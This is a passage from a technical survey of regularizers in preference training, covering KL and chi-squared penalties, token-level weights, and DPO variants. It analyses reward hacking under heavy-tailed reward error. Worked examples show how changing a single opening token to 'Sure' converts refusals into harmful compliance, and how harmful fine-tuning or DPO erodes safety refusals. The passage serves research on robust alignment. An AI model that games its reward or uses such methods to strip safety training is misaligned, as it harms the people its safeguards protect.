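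The proof assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the network can represent the optimum and that implicit rewards are bounded. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can give this kind of guarantee for arbitrary preferences, which may be circular.

They tested χPO by training a model with a billion parameters to summarize posts. GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline's.

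| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference at the usual setting (first row) is within the noise. χPO's advantage appears with long training or a badly chosen β. Part of that advantage comes from its stronger penalty at the same β, so a fairer test would compare the two methods after their policies had moved equally far.

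### Rare errors with very large rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a more extreme failure of reverse KL. They treat the measured reward as true value plus error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential, a policy can reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model while being no more useful than that model.

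The construction takes all responses with an error above a threshold t and raises their combined probability to 10/t, so they contribute at least 10 units to the average reward, whatever t is. Suppose the reference model gives these responses a combined probability of 1/t³.

| Threshold | Reference probability | New probability | Reverse KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
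| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100 million |

The KL divergence is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of the factor by which it has risen. As t increases, the new probability falls in proportion to 1/t. For a heavy-tailed error, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the product shrinks towards zero. Chi-squared uses the factor itself instead of its logarithm, so it grows. By the same inequality as before, the average reward can rise by at most its standard deviation under the reference model times the square root of chi-squared. This bound gives no protection if the tail is so heavy that the standard deviation is infinite.

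Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. But they doubt that independence holds in practice, and suggest that its failure explains why RLHF still over-optimizes light-tailed rewards.

Tests of two open reward models mostly found light tails, although one result on random text was ambiguous. A “worst case” was also estimated by searching for text with extremely high reward. Producing the best text found 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out worse cases.

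Training may never find such policies, and the same caveat applies to Cohen and colleagues' theorem about imitators. Bounding the reward prevents the problem, but a bounded reward can be wrong where real gains and losses are heavy-tailed, as in stock trading.

### Penalizing the states an agent reaches

When a model acts in an environment, small changes in its actions can lead to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates this with a simulated insulin controller whose reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the action probabilities, but glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

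They therefore penalize change in the occupancy measure, which is the distribution of states an agent visits and actions it takes there, with later steps discounted. Their theorem assumes that the measured reward has a correlation r with the true reward under the base policy, their name for the reference. Measuring each reward in its own standard deviations, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in measured reward − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared))

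With r = 0.8 and a chi-squared of 1, a measured gain above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees a true improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost all penalties on action probabilities cannot give a general guarantee of this kind.

The table shows true rewards from three of their simulations, where higher is better.

| Training | Glucose control | Pandemic policy | Traffic control |
|---|---|---|---|
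| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.3 | −2.28 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | −29.6 | −57.38 |
| KL on actions | −73.4 | −12.2 | −1.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −74.8 | −12.3 | −1.29 |
| KL on states and actions | −48.9 | −11.7 | −1.25 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −47.6 | −11.2 | −1.15 |

In glucose control, comparing states as well as actions mattered far more than replacing KL with chi-squared. This result uses the coefficient that gave each penalty its highest true reward, which a developer usually can't observe. Comparing states also requires an extra network to estimate how the visited states differ from the base policy's.

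For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. In that setting, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. The choice matters more for a language model that uses tools over many steps, where the states might include deleted files or sent messages.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tighten the guarantee by training against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. With r = 0.8, a chi-squared of 1 and a measured gain of 0.9, the guaranteed true gain rises from 0.38 under Laidlaw and colleagues' formula to 0.46 under the newer one. In five simulated environments, the newer method consistently achieved higher worst-case reward than the original.

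### Minority answers

A regularizer may also have to preserve answers that a minority prefers. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reward model captures this exactly. The reward gap is then log(0.6 / 0.4), so the optimum under reverse KL multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by 1.5^(1/β). If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the optimal policy gives A 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, it gives B less than once in 10¹⁷ answers.

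Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They stress that it can occur even with a perfect reward model, and that the reference model adds its own bias. If the reference model produces A 90% of the time, the optimum at β = 1 produces A 93% of the time.

Replacing KL with another f-divergence doesn't remove this bias. At the optimum, responses with equal rewards have equal values of z, so they keep the reference model's proportions. If people like two answers equally but the reference model favours one by 100 to 1, the optimal policy also does under forward KL and chi-squared.

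Xiao and colleagues instead reward entropy with a coefficient of 1, which makes each response's probability proportional to exp(reward) and reproduces the 60–40 split. This amounts to using a uniform reference, so they restrict it to responses that resemble natural language. For Llama-2-7B, their method reduced the divergence between the trained model and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. Reproducing the split makes sense for questions of taste, but on a factual question the model would repeat a misconception as often as people prefer it.

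*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about tasks with several correct answers. A small β or equal rewards tend to produce a concentrated optimum under either direction of KL. The paper's remedy is to rescale the rewards so that every high-reward region gets substantial probability. For example, under reverse KL at β = 0.5, the rarer answer would need a bonus of 0.5 × log 100, or 2.3 units, to offset a 100-to-1 imbalance.

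*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that KL prevents collapse because the optimum gives nonzero probability to every response that the reference model can produce. The optimum does have this property, but the probability can be negligible, such as 1 in 10¹⁷. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that one strategy takes nearly all the probability once its reward lead is large enough relative to β. In their experiments on mathematical reasoning, training eventually collapsed both with a KL penalty and with one based on the related Jensen-Shannon divergence.

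Other papers attribute mode collapse to the direction of the divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) proposes fitting the policy to its target by forward KL, which penalizes the policy for missing any response that the target makes likely. This can help when training drops answers that the target contains. But if the target gives the minority answer 2% of the time, a perfect fit does the same. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how, when the network can't represent the target, a small β favours whichever available policy has the highest average reward, even if it gives very few different answers.

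Experiments don't consistently favour one direction. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that raising β sharply reduced reverse KL while forward KL fell much more slowly, which suggests the policy was still dropping responses. A developer who cares about lost responses should therefore log forward KL too, even when penalizing reverse KL. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better for mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the model's answers more varied than was useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found forward KL clearly better, but its reference was a modified copy of the current policy, so there was less reason to keep the policy close to it. These last two experiments measured task performance, so they give little guidance on preserving a range of values.

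### Distances that depend on meaning

None of the f-divergences depends on what responses mean. If a paraphrase of a flattering reply and a lie were equally probable under the reference model, the penalty for shifting probability from the flattering reply to the paraphrase is the same as for shifting it to the lie.

One remedy is to sort responses into groups and penalize only changes in the groups' probabilities. The KL divergence over whole responses equals the divergence over groups plus the average divergence within them. In the earlier example of 40 harmless word choices, all 48 nats come from divergence within groups, so this penalty would not apply to the wording changes. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* groups mathematical solutions by whether training on one solution makes another more likely. The groups largely matched recognizable solution methods, which suggests that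 some groupings by meaning also reflect how a network learns.

Optimal transport assigns a distance to each pair of responses. Turning one distribution into the other means moving probability between responses, and each move counts as the amount moved times the distance. The divergence is the smallest possible total. Total variation is the special case in which any two different responses are one unit apart.

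Suppose a developer sets the distance between flattery and candour at 1, and the distance from either to deception at 5. With the same rewards as before and β = 0.5, turning flattery into candour gains 1 unit of reward and incurs a penalty of 0.5. Turning flattery into deception gains 2 units but incurs a penalty of 2.5. The optimal policy is therefore candid 99% of the time and deceptive 1%, a better result than any of the f-divergences gave.

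That result comes from the distances, which in effect encode a judgment that deception is worse than flattery. A real system would need a model to estimate the distance between any two responses, and that model's mistakes would become part of the prior. If it classified a convincing lie as candid, the penalty would count the lie as a small change.

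## Penalizing change token by token

A penalty that sums next-token KL divergences along the policy's own responses is, by the chain rule, exactly the same prior as the standard penalty on whole responses. The prior changes only if the developer alters that sum, commonly by weighting some positions more than others, capping the divergence at each position, dividing the total by the length of the response, or measuring the divergences on text from a fixed dataset.

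### One word that turns a refusal into compliance

Suppose a reference model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time. The other 1% of its replies open with "Sure" and go on to comply. A policy that always complies only has to change the first token, because the reference model already continues "Sure" with an answer. The standard penalty for this policy is log(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, all of it at the first token.

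Averaged over a 200-token reply, the loss of a refusal comes to 0.023 nats per token. A policy that kept refusing but shifted every 50–50 choice between two words to 61–39 would have the same average. A developer who logs only the average can't tell a mild change of style from the loss of a refusal.

A cap on the divergence at each token restricts a change concentrated in one token much more than a change spread across many. With a cap of 0.1 nats per token, "Sure" can rise from 1% to only about 8%, however large the reward for complying. The same cap lets an even choice between two words shift to 72% to 28% at every position, for a total divergence of 20 nats over 200 tokens.

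The cap works this well only if the decision is made at a single token. Suppose a reply can switch from refusing to complying at any of ten points, such as the start of each sentence, and the reference model switches with probability 1% at each. A policy that raises each probability to 8% stays within the cap at every token but complies in 57% of its replies, compared with 10% for the reference model.

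PPO's clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its value under the policy that generated the latest data. That policy changes during training, so clipping, like a moving reference, doesn't limit the total change.

### A separate coefficient at each position

To see what position weights do, give each position t its own coefficient β_t and a reward r_t for each possible next token. With the preceding text held fixed, the objective at that position is

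average of r_t − β_t × KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_ref(· | x, y₍<t₎) )

This is the standard objective with single tokens in place of whole responses, so its optimum has the same form. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, write it as

π*(y_t | x, y₍<t₎) = π_ref(y_t | x, y₍<t₎) exp(r_t / β_t) / Z_t

where Z_t makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing by a small β_t magnifies the reward, so a small coefficient marks a place where the objective permits change. If "Sure" has a reward 1 unit above the refusal's opening, the optimum is as follows.

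| β_t at the first token | Optimal probability of "Sure" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

A cap is equivalent to a coefficient that rises with the reward. The cap of 0.1 nats has the same effect on "Sure" as a β_t of 0.46 when the lead is 1 unit, and a β_t of 4.6 when the lead is 10 units.

### Dividing by length

If every reply to a prompt has T tokens, dividing the penalty by T is the same as dividing β by T. A value of β that gives an effective coefficient of 0.5 for 200-token replies gives 0.1 for 1,000-token replies. With the same 1-unit lead for complying, the optimal policy would comply 6.9% of the time with 200-token replies and 99.6% of the time with 1,000-token replies.

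When reply lengths vary, a policy can also shrink the average penalty for a decisive word by writing more. Doubling the reply's length with text that the reference model would have written halves that average.

Dividing by length doesn't always have this effect. Zhang trains a policy by least squares, fitting β log(π/π_ref) for each response to its reward minus a constant. Dividing each response's squared error by its length leaves the target policy unchanged, because a policy with no errors still has none. The division does affect the trained policy when the network can't fit every response, since a 100-token response then counts ten times as much as a 1,000-token response with the same error. Averaging the log-ratio over tokens before computing the error changes the target itself. A developer can tell whether a division by length in training code changes the target by checking whether it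 applies to the squared error or to the log-ratio.

### Holding the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens suggested an obvious use for position weights. Fine-tuning on harmful examples can undo the training by changing those few tokens back. In the same 2024 paper they proposed a fine-tuning loss that resists this, with the safety-trained model as the reference. For each token of a training response, the loss is

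−(2/β_t) log σ( β_t log[ π(y_t | x, y₍<t₎) / π_ref(y_t | x, y₍<t₎) ] )

They set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. At the start, every token has the same influence on the update as in ordinary fine-tuning. That influence shrinks as the token's probability rises above the reference model's, and a larger β_t makes it shrink faster. A token that has become five times as likely as under the reference model keeps 8% of its original influence at β_t = 2 and 92% at β_t = 0.1.

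After ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered nearly 90% of harmful test requests, compared with about 5% after fine-tuning with the weighted loss.

Fixed positions are reasonable only if the model decides at the start of its reply. The model in *ShallowDefend*, for example, decides only after assessing the request. A loss that strongly penalizes changes to the first five tokens would protect the opening of the assessment but leave the decision almost free to change. For such a model, the strong coefficients would have to apply wherever the decision occurs.

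### Measuring change on a fixed dataset

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced TDPO, which uses the same β at every position. Its objective, however, measures the next-token divergence after prefixes taken from the preference data instead of the policy. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) also take prefixes from the data in *TGDPO*. They explain that if the prefixes came from the policy, their distribution would change along with it, making the problem much harder to solve.

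Substituting dataset responses for the policy's own can greatly change how heavily a behaviour is penalized. Suppose a developer wants the model to recover from a bad start by refusing even after it has opened with "Sure". After that opening, the reference model recovers 1% of the time and the new policy always does. Both open with "Sure" 1% of the time. On the policy's own responses, the recovery adds 0.01 × 4.6, or 0.046 nats, to the penalty. If the dataset pairs a refusal with a compliant reply for each request, half of its responses open with "Sure", and the recovery adds 2.3 nats, 50 times as much.

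A fixed dataset therefore discourages this kind of safety training, which matters when an attacker can write the opening of the reply. It also discourages harmful changes that appear only after unusual openings, if the dataset includes such openings. But if the policy starts producing kinds of text that the dataset lacks, its behavior on that text adds nothing to the penalty.

TDPO's loss isn't simply DPO plus a penalty. Zeng and colleagues observed that DPO's policy diverged from the reference faster along rejected film reviews than along chosen ones. Their derivation adds two terms to DPO's margin between the implicit rewards:

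margin = DPO margin + β × (divergence along the chosen response) − β × (divergence along the rejected response)

Each divergence is a sum of KL(π_ref ‖ π) over positions. Training raises the margin, which discourages divergence on rejected responses but encourages it on chosen ones. A second version of TDPO treats the chosen response's term as a constant, so training no longer encourages divergence there. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, this version reached 67.3% accuracy on preference pairs and an entropy of 4.9, both higher than DPO's.

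### Weights that training learns

A developer can learn the weights during training instead of choosing them by hand. In *SparsePO*, Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024) multiply β at each position by a mask m_t between 0 and 1, so that β_t = βm_t. They reason that only a few words usually determine a preference, so only a few positions need to stay close to the reference model. One version computes the mask from the reference model's internal activations. Another trains a small network to produce it, with an output function that sets many values to exactly zero.

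They tested the method by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, at values of β from 0.01 to 20. The version based on activations gave higher rewards than DPO at moderate divergence, while the learned masks spread the results over a much wider range of divergence. In the version with separate masks for rewards and divergences, about 80% of the reward mask's values were zero at the start of training, and as few as 20% were zero by the end. On reasoning tasks, the method scored up to 2 percentage points higher than other preference methods.

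In the resulting loss, the mask also multiplies the token's log-ratio, so a zero in the mask does not leave the token completely free to change. If both masks are zero, the token has neither a penalty nor a training signal, and changes only as a side effect of training on other tokens. In the film-review experiment, sparser divergence masks went with less divergence per token, the reverse of what the objective alone would suggest. However, raising β produced both effects, so the masks may not be the cause.

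The same problem affects any method with position-specific coefficients. At the optimum, a token's reward is β_t log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends on the preceding text, so its log-ratio enters the preference margin with weight β_t. If β_t is 0.1 at an opening word and 1 at a filler word, the objective permits ten times as much change at the opening word for the same reward. But a preference label applies to the whole response and doesn't show which word was responsible for it. If the two log-ratios can move independently, the first training steps change each in proportion to its weight, so the opening word moves only a tenth as far as the filler word. With few preference pairs, training may therefore change the tokens with small β_t least, even though the objective was meant to let them change most.

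Zhao and colleagues avoid this, apparently by accident. They define a token's "credit" as c_t = β/β_t and multiply its implicit reward by that, but their formula for the optimum implies a factor of β_t/β, so their loss doesn't follow from the objective they start with. The loss still moves high-credit tokens further in early training, as they intended.

The credit depends on how far the token's probability has already moved from the reference model's and how uncertain the reference model was at that position. There is a theoretical argument for dividing the first by the second. For "Sure", after a rise from 1% to 8%, this ratio is about 70 times as large as for a 50–50 choice between two words that has shifted to 72–28. The ratio is unstable where the reference model is nearly certain, so Zhao and colleagues train a small network to combine the two quantities, and rescale the credits to average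 1 within each response. If the network roughly follows the ratio, the method concentrates change on decisive words, which would be risky if some labels rewarded the wrong decision.

The credits change as the policy changes. In one run, only 34% of the tokens that ranked in the top fifth by credit early in training still ranked there at the end. Developers can't determine such a prior before training starts, so those who use the method should log the credits.

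On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained with about 60,000 pairs, the results were mixed:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| Credits computed once, then fixed | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 |
| TGDPO | 42.5% | 40.5% | 7.9 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

The first two benchmarks compare responses with those of a GPT-4 model, and the third gives absolute ratings. Se-DPO gained nearly 10 points on AlpacaEval 2 but had the lowest MT-Bench score of the four. Zhao and colleagues don't explain this trade-off. Keeping the credits fixed improved little on DPO, so most of the gain came from updating them.

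TGDPO, the method of Zhu and colleagues, scales β by a function of each token's reward, so two candidates for the same position can have different coefficients. The token rewards can come from a model already trained with DPO. The optimum divides each candidate's reward by its own coefficient, which can reverse their order. When it does, the method changes the reward as well as the prior. For example, a token with reward 2 and coefficient 4 falls behind one with reward 1 and coefficient 1.

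### A comparison at every position

*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) changes the preference model and leaves β the same everywhere. Its method, token-level Bregman preference optimization (TBPO), assumes that at every position the chosen response's next token tends to beat the rejected response's, with Bradley-Terry probabilities. The two tokens usually follow different text, so the loss includes a weight w_t that corrects for one prefix being better than the other. Although w_t is called a weight, it is not a coefficient on the penalty.

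In DPO, a large change at one token can supply the whole margin for a pair. TBPO makes a separate comparison at each position, so a large change at the first token of a 200-token response doesn't satisfy the comparisons at the other 199. TBPO's loss therefore favours policies that spread their changes along the response, even if a single word accounts for the rater's choice.

The loss also averages over only as many positions as the shorter response has. When the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 150, the loss omits the last 50 tokens of the chosen response. If a rater chose the longer response because of a warning in its final paragraph, training would give the model no direct signal to produce that warning.

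Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. The table gives the average scores, using the better of two versions of TBPO for each model.

| Model | DPO | TDPO | TBPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.3 | 58.4 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.2 | 67.9 | 70.5 |

TBPO did best on both models, while TDPO was worse than DPO on one and better on the other. Zhu and colleagues also found TDPO very close to DPO. These scores measure general ability, not whether the methods preserve a model's refusals or honesty.

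### Where the token-level optimum differs

Even with equal weights, an objective that treats each position separately can have a different optimum from the whole-response objective. Zhang compares the two objectives. In the token-level one, a token's reward is its advantage, which is how much better than average the final reward is if the reference model writes the rest of the response after that token. TDPO's objective also uses this advantage.

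Suppose the reference model opens half its replies with a quick refusal, which has a reward of 1. The other half open with an assessment of the request. Of these, half go on to a careful answer with a reward of 2 and half to a careless one with a reward of 0. At β = 0.5, the two optima are:

| Reply | Reference model | Whole-response optimum | Token-level optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick refusal | 50% | 21% | 50% |
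| Assessment, then careful answer | 25% | 78% | 49% |
| Assessment, then careless answer | 25% | 1% | 1% |

When the reference model finishes the reply, both openings earn an average reward of 1, so the token-level objective gives neither an advantage. But the trained policy would almost always finish an assessment well, and the whole-response optimum reflects this. The token-level version thus favours openings that work well when the reference model completes them and undervalues those that work well only after further training.

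Zhang proves that the two optima agree only in special cases. To recover the whole-response optimum, one can score each prefix by β times the log of the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference model's continuations, instead of by the average reward. This requires an estimate for every prefix, which the final rewards alone don't provide.

For agents that use tools, the whole-response formula can assign probabilities that no policy can achieve. Suppose an agent has only one available action, after which a tool succeeds or fails with equal probability. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. At β = 0.5, the formula gives success a probability of 88%, although every policy succeeds 50% of the time. The token-level version changes only the probabilities of the agent's own choices, so it leaves the tool's success rate at 50%.

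Zhang's results are theoretical and have not yet been tested at large scale. The method also uses the policy that generated the latest data as its reference, so it has the same drawback as other moving references.

### Steady drift and decisive words

The weights determine whether a prior mainly penalizes changes to decisive words or gradual drift. The policy that always opens with "Sure" changes one decisive word, while another policy might keep refusing but differ from the reference model by 0.05 nats at each of 200 tokens. That difference is enough to turn an even choice between two words into about 66–34 each time, and could make the refusals noticeably colder or more flattering.

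| Penalty | Always opens with "Sure" | Drifts by 0.05 nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over tokens | 4.6 | 10 |
| Average over tokens | 0.023 | 0.05 |
| Sum, with the first five tokens weighted 20 times as much | 92 | 14.8 |
| Sum, with the first token weighted a tenth as much | 0.46 | 10 |
| Cap of 0.1 nats per token | not allowed | allowed, no penalty |

At any one position, the penalty for the decisive word, "Sure", is about 90 times the penalty for drift. When the penalties are summed over the reply, drift has the larger total once the reply exceeds 92 tokens. When they are averaged, the penalty for drift stays at 0.05 nats at any length, while the penalty for "Sure" shrinks towards zero as replies get longer.

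If the decision comes early, extra weight on the first few tokens penalizes a change to the decisive word much more than a gradual drift across many tokens. A low weight on that word has the opposite effect, which is useful if the reference model refuses too often but dangerous if its refusals are sound. A cap on the change at each token prevents a sudden change to the decisive word but allows the drift without penalty.

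A developer who wants to prevent both can combine a cap with a limit on the total. With a cap of 0.1 nats per token and a limit of 5 nats per reply, "Sure" can't rise above 8%, and drift over 200 tokens can't average more than 0.025 nats per token.

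## What direct preference training learns from few pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same optimum as the KL-penalized objective. On a finite set of pairs, however, training can drive the DPO loss towards zero without bringing the policy close to that optimum. The trained model then depends heavily on the starting weights, the length of training and how training on some responses changes the probabilities of others.

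### A margin with no upper limit

For one pair, the DPO loss is −log σ(β × margin), where the margin is the log-ratio of policy to reference probability for the chosen response minus the same log-ratio for the rejected one. Most datasets label each pair only once, so the loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, for any β, and a perfect fit needs an infinite margin. At β = 0.1, predicting the label with 98% confidence takes a margin of log(49) / 0.1, or about 39 nats.

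A policy can have a margin of 39 nats and a tiny KL divergence, because the divergence averages over everything the policy writes, while the margin depends on only two responses. Suppose the chosen reply about a business plan is candid, the rejected one is deceptive, and each kind of reply counts as a single response. All three trained policies below can have a margin of 39 nats or more.

| Policy | Flattering | Candid | Deceptive | KL from reference, in nats |
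|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0 |
| Stops deceiving | 91% | 9% | almost 0 | 0.01 |
| Always candid | almost 0 | 100% | almost 0 | 2.41 |
| Always flatters | 100% | 0.0004% | almost 0 | 0.11 |

An explicit KL penalty would favour the policy that only stops deceiving. The DPO loss can be the same for all three policies, because it doesn't depend on where the probability taken from the rejected reply goes. In the last row, the log-probability of candid replies has fallen by 10 nats, but that of deceptive replies has fallen by 49, so the pair still counts as well fitted.

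If the model had a separate adjustable score for each kind of reply, gradient descent would raise the candid score, lower the deceptive score by the same amount and leave the flattering score unchanged. By the time the margin reached 39 nats, the model would almost always be candid. Real networks compute all their scores from shared internal states, so training them can produce a different result.

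Raising the probability of a long chosen response also adds practically nothing to the KL divergence. For example, a 200-token reply might have a probability of e^−150, and raising it to e^−111 supplies the whole margin. Nearly all the divergence of a DPO-trained policy therefore comes from side effects on responses outside the dataset.

### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied drops in the chosen response's probability during preference training, which they call likelihood displacement. The drop is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, but it can also move to responses with the opposite meaning.

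A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its internal state and a vector stored for that token, called the token's unembedding. Training on a preference between two single-token responses moves the internal state in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. Every other token's score rises or falls depending on how its unembedding aligns with that direction.

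In a toy case, each token has one number on a scale from disagreement to agreement: +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its hidden state in the direction −1 − (−2) = +1, towards agreement. If the model starts with 85% "No", 10% "Yes" and 5% "Never", it answers "Yes" 86% of the time once the margin of "No" over "Never" has grown by 2 nats. This calculation leaves out the direct updates to the unembeddings of "No" and "Never", which favour "No".

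Razin and colleagues saw this happen in real models. In each run, they used DPO to train a model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, with one-token responses. They averaged the results over ten prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained.

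For longer responses, the analysis scores how similarly the model represents a chosen and a rejected response. The score is the inner product of the two responses' summed internal states, minus the squared norm of the chosen response's sum. On subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a higher score always went with a larger fall in the chosen responses' probability. The edit distance between the two responses, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the fall.

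Most worryingly, DPO can make a model refuse unsafe requests less often even when the training data favours refusals. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two replies to each request from the model itself, and marked refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of the prompts both replies were refusals, so DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on test prompts.

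Even an exact KL penalty might not have prevented this. If the refusal rate had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4% on every prompt, the divergence could have been as small as 0.37 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty would then be 0.04 units of reward.

When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, DPO raised the refusal rate. Adding an imitation loss on the chosen responses also prevented the fall in refusals, but raised them less than filtering the data did. A developer with few pairs should therefore check how many of them contrast the values in question, since a pair of refusals with different wording may do more harm than good.

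Displacement is probably often harmless in general instruction following, where DPO has a good record, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge. Lambert writes that the exact effect of displacement in practice is not well known.

### Finite margins and margins per token

Identity preference optimization (IPO), introduced by Azar and colleagues, replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

(margin − 1/(2τ))²

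Here τ plays the role of β. At τ = 0.1, the target margin is 5 nats, and overshooting it raises the loss. With β and τ both at 0.1, the best-fitting margins when several people label the same pair are as follows.

| Share who choose the first response | DPO margin, in nats | IPO margin, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 |
| 98% | 38.9 | 4.8 |
| 100% | unlimited | 5 |

A pair with a single label belongs in the last row, where IPO's coefficient still determines how far the two responses move apart but DPO's no longer affects the optimum. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports a synthetic experiment by Azar and colleagues in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it.

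A finite target also limits how far the data can correct the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2τ) nats, a policy with zero IPO loss still favours it. At τ = 0.1, this threshold is 5 nats, or odds of about 148 to 1.

IPO doesn't determine where the freed probability goes either. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows this using an example with three responses and preference data on only the first two. IPO fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two, but both can shrink together until the third response has most of the probability, and the KL divergence from the reference model can then be unbounded. Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with IPO as well.

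SimPO, the reference-free method that compares average log-probabilities per token, has the loss

−log σ( β × (average for chosen − average for rejected) − γ )

where γ is a target margin. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, average over tokens because a longer response has a lower total log-probability, so a loss on totals would have to inflate long responses whenever the rater chose the longer one. They also want the training score to match how models generate text. After DPO, only about half of their training pairs had a higher average log-probability for the chosen response.

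SimPO keeps pushing the chosen and rejected responses apart after the gap between them reaches its target. At β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the pair reaches the target when the chosen response's average log-probability per token is 0.25 nats higher than the rejected one's, and the pair still has half its maximum influence on training at that point. Raising the sigmoid in the loss to 0.98 takes a lead of 2.2 nats per token, or about 440 nats in total if each response has 200 tokens.

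SimPO's loss has no reference model, so something else has to keep the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues measured a low KL divergence, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of large models. Bhatia and colleagues attribute SimPO's modest effect on values to its margin, γ. Their own test counts against this, because changing γ over a wide range left the drift largely unchanged. SimPO's learning rate, which was much lower than DPO's, seems a more likely cause.

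### Where the loss resembles a KL penalty

DPO does contain something like a KL penalty at the start of training. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, expand the loss around a margin m of zero. For DPO this gives

loss ≈ 0.69 − βm/2 + β²m²/8

The middle term favours a larger margin, and the squared term limits its growth. If both responses in each pair are sampled from the current policy, the average gradient of the squared term is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence.

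This resemblance holds only when the margins are small and the current policy would produce the pairs. If the pairs come from the reference model, both conditions hold at first, but training makes both less true. At β = 0.1, the approximate loss is lowest at a margin of 20 nats and would pull the policy back from larger margins, but the true loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The squared term also restrains only the responses the reference model gave, even after the policy has moved away from that model, so a response missing from the data can become common without affecting the term.

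Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the failure with a choice among four actions. For large β, the gradients of the squared term and of the KL divergence point in nearly the same direction. As β shrinks, the angle between them grows quickly and they can oppose each other, in which case reducing the squared term increases the KL divergence.

Their remedy multiplies each pair's loss by the policy-to-reference probability ratios of its two responses, with a limit on extreme values. Without that limit, if the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 5 nats and the chosen one's hasn't changed, the pair's weight is 0.007, so further training on that pair does little to lower the rejected response's probability. In their experiments this reduced over-optimization, especially at small β. But reweighting doesn't add responses to the data, so with a few hundred pairs, most of what the policy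 might generate remains unchecked.

### Beta as a step size

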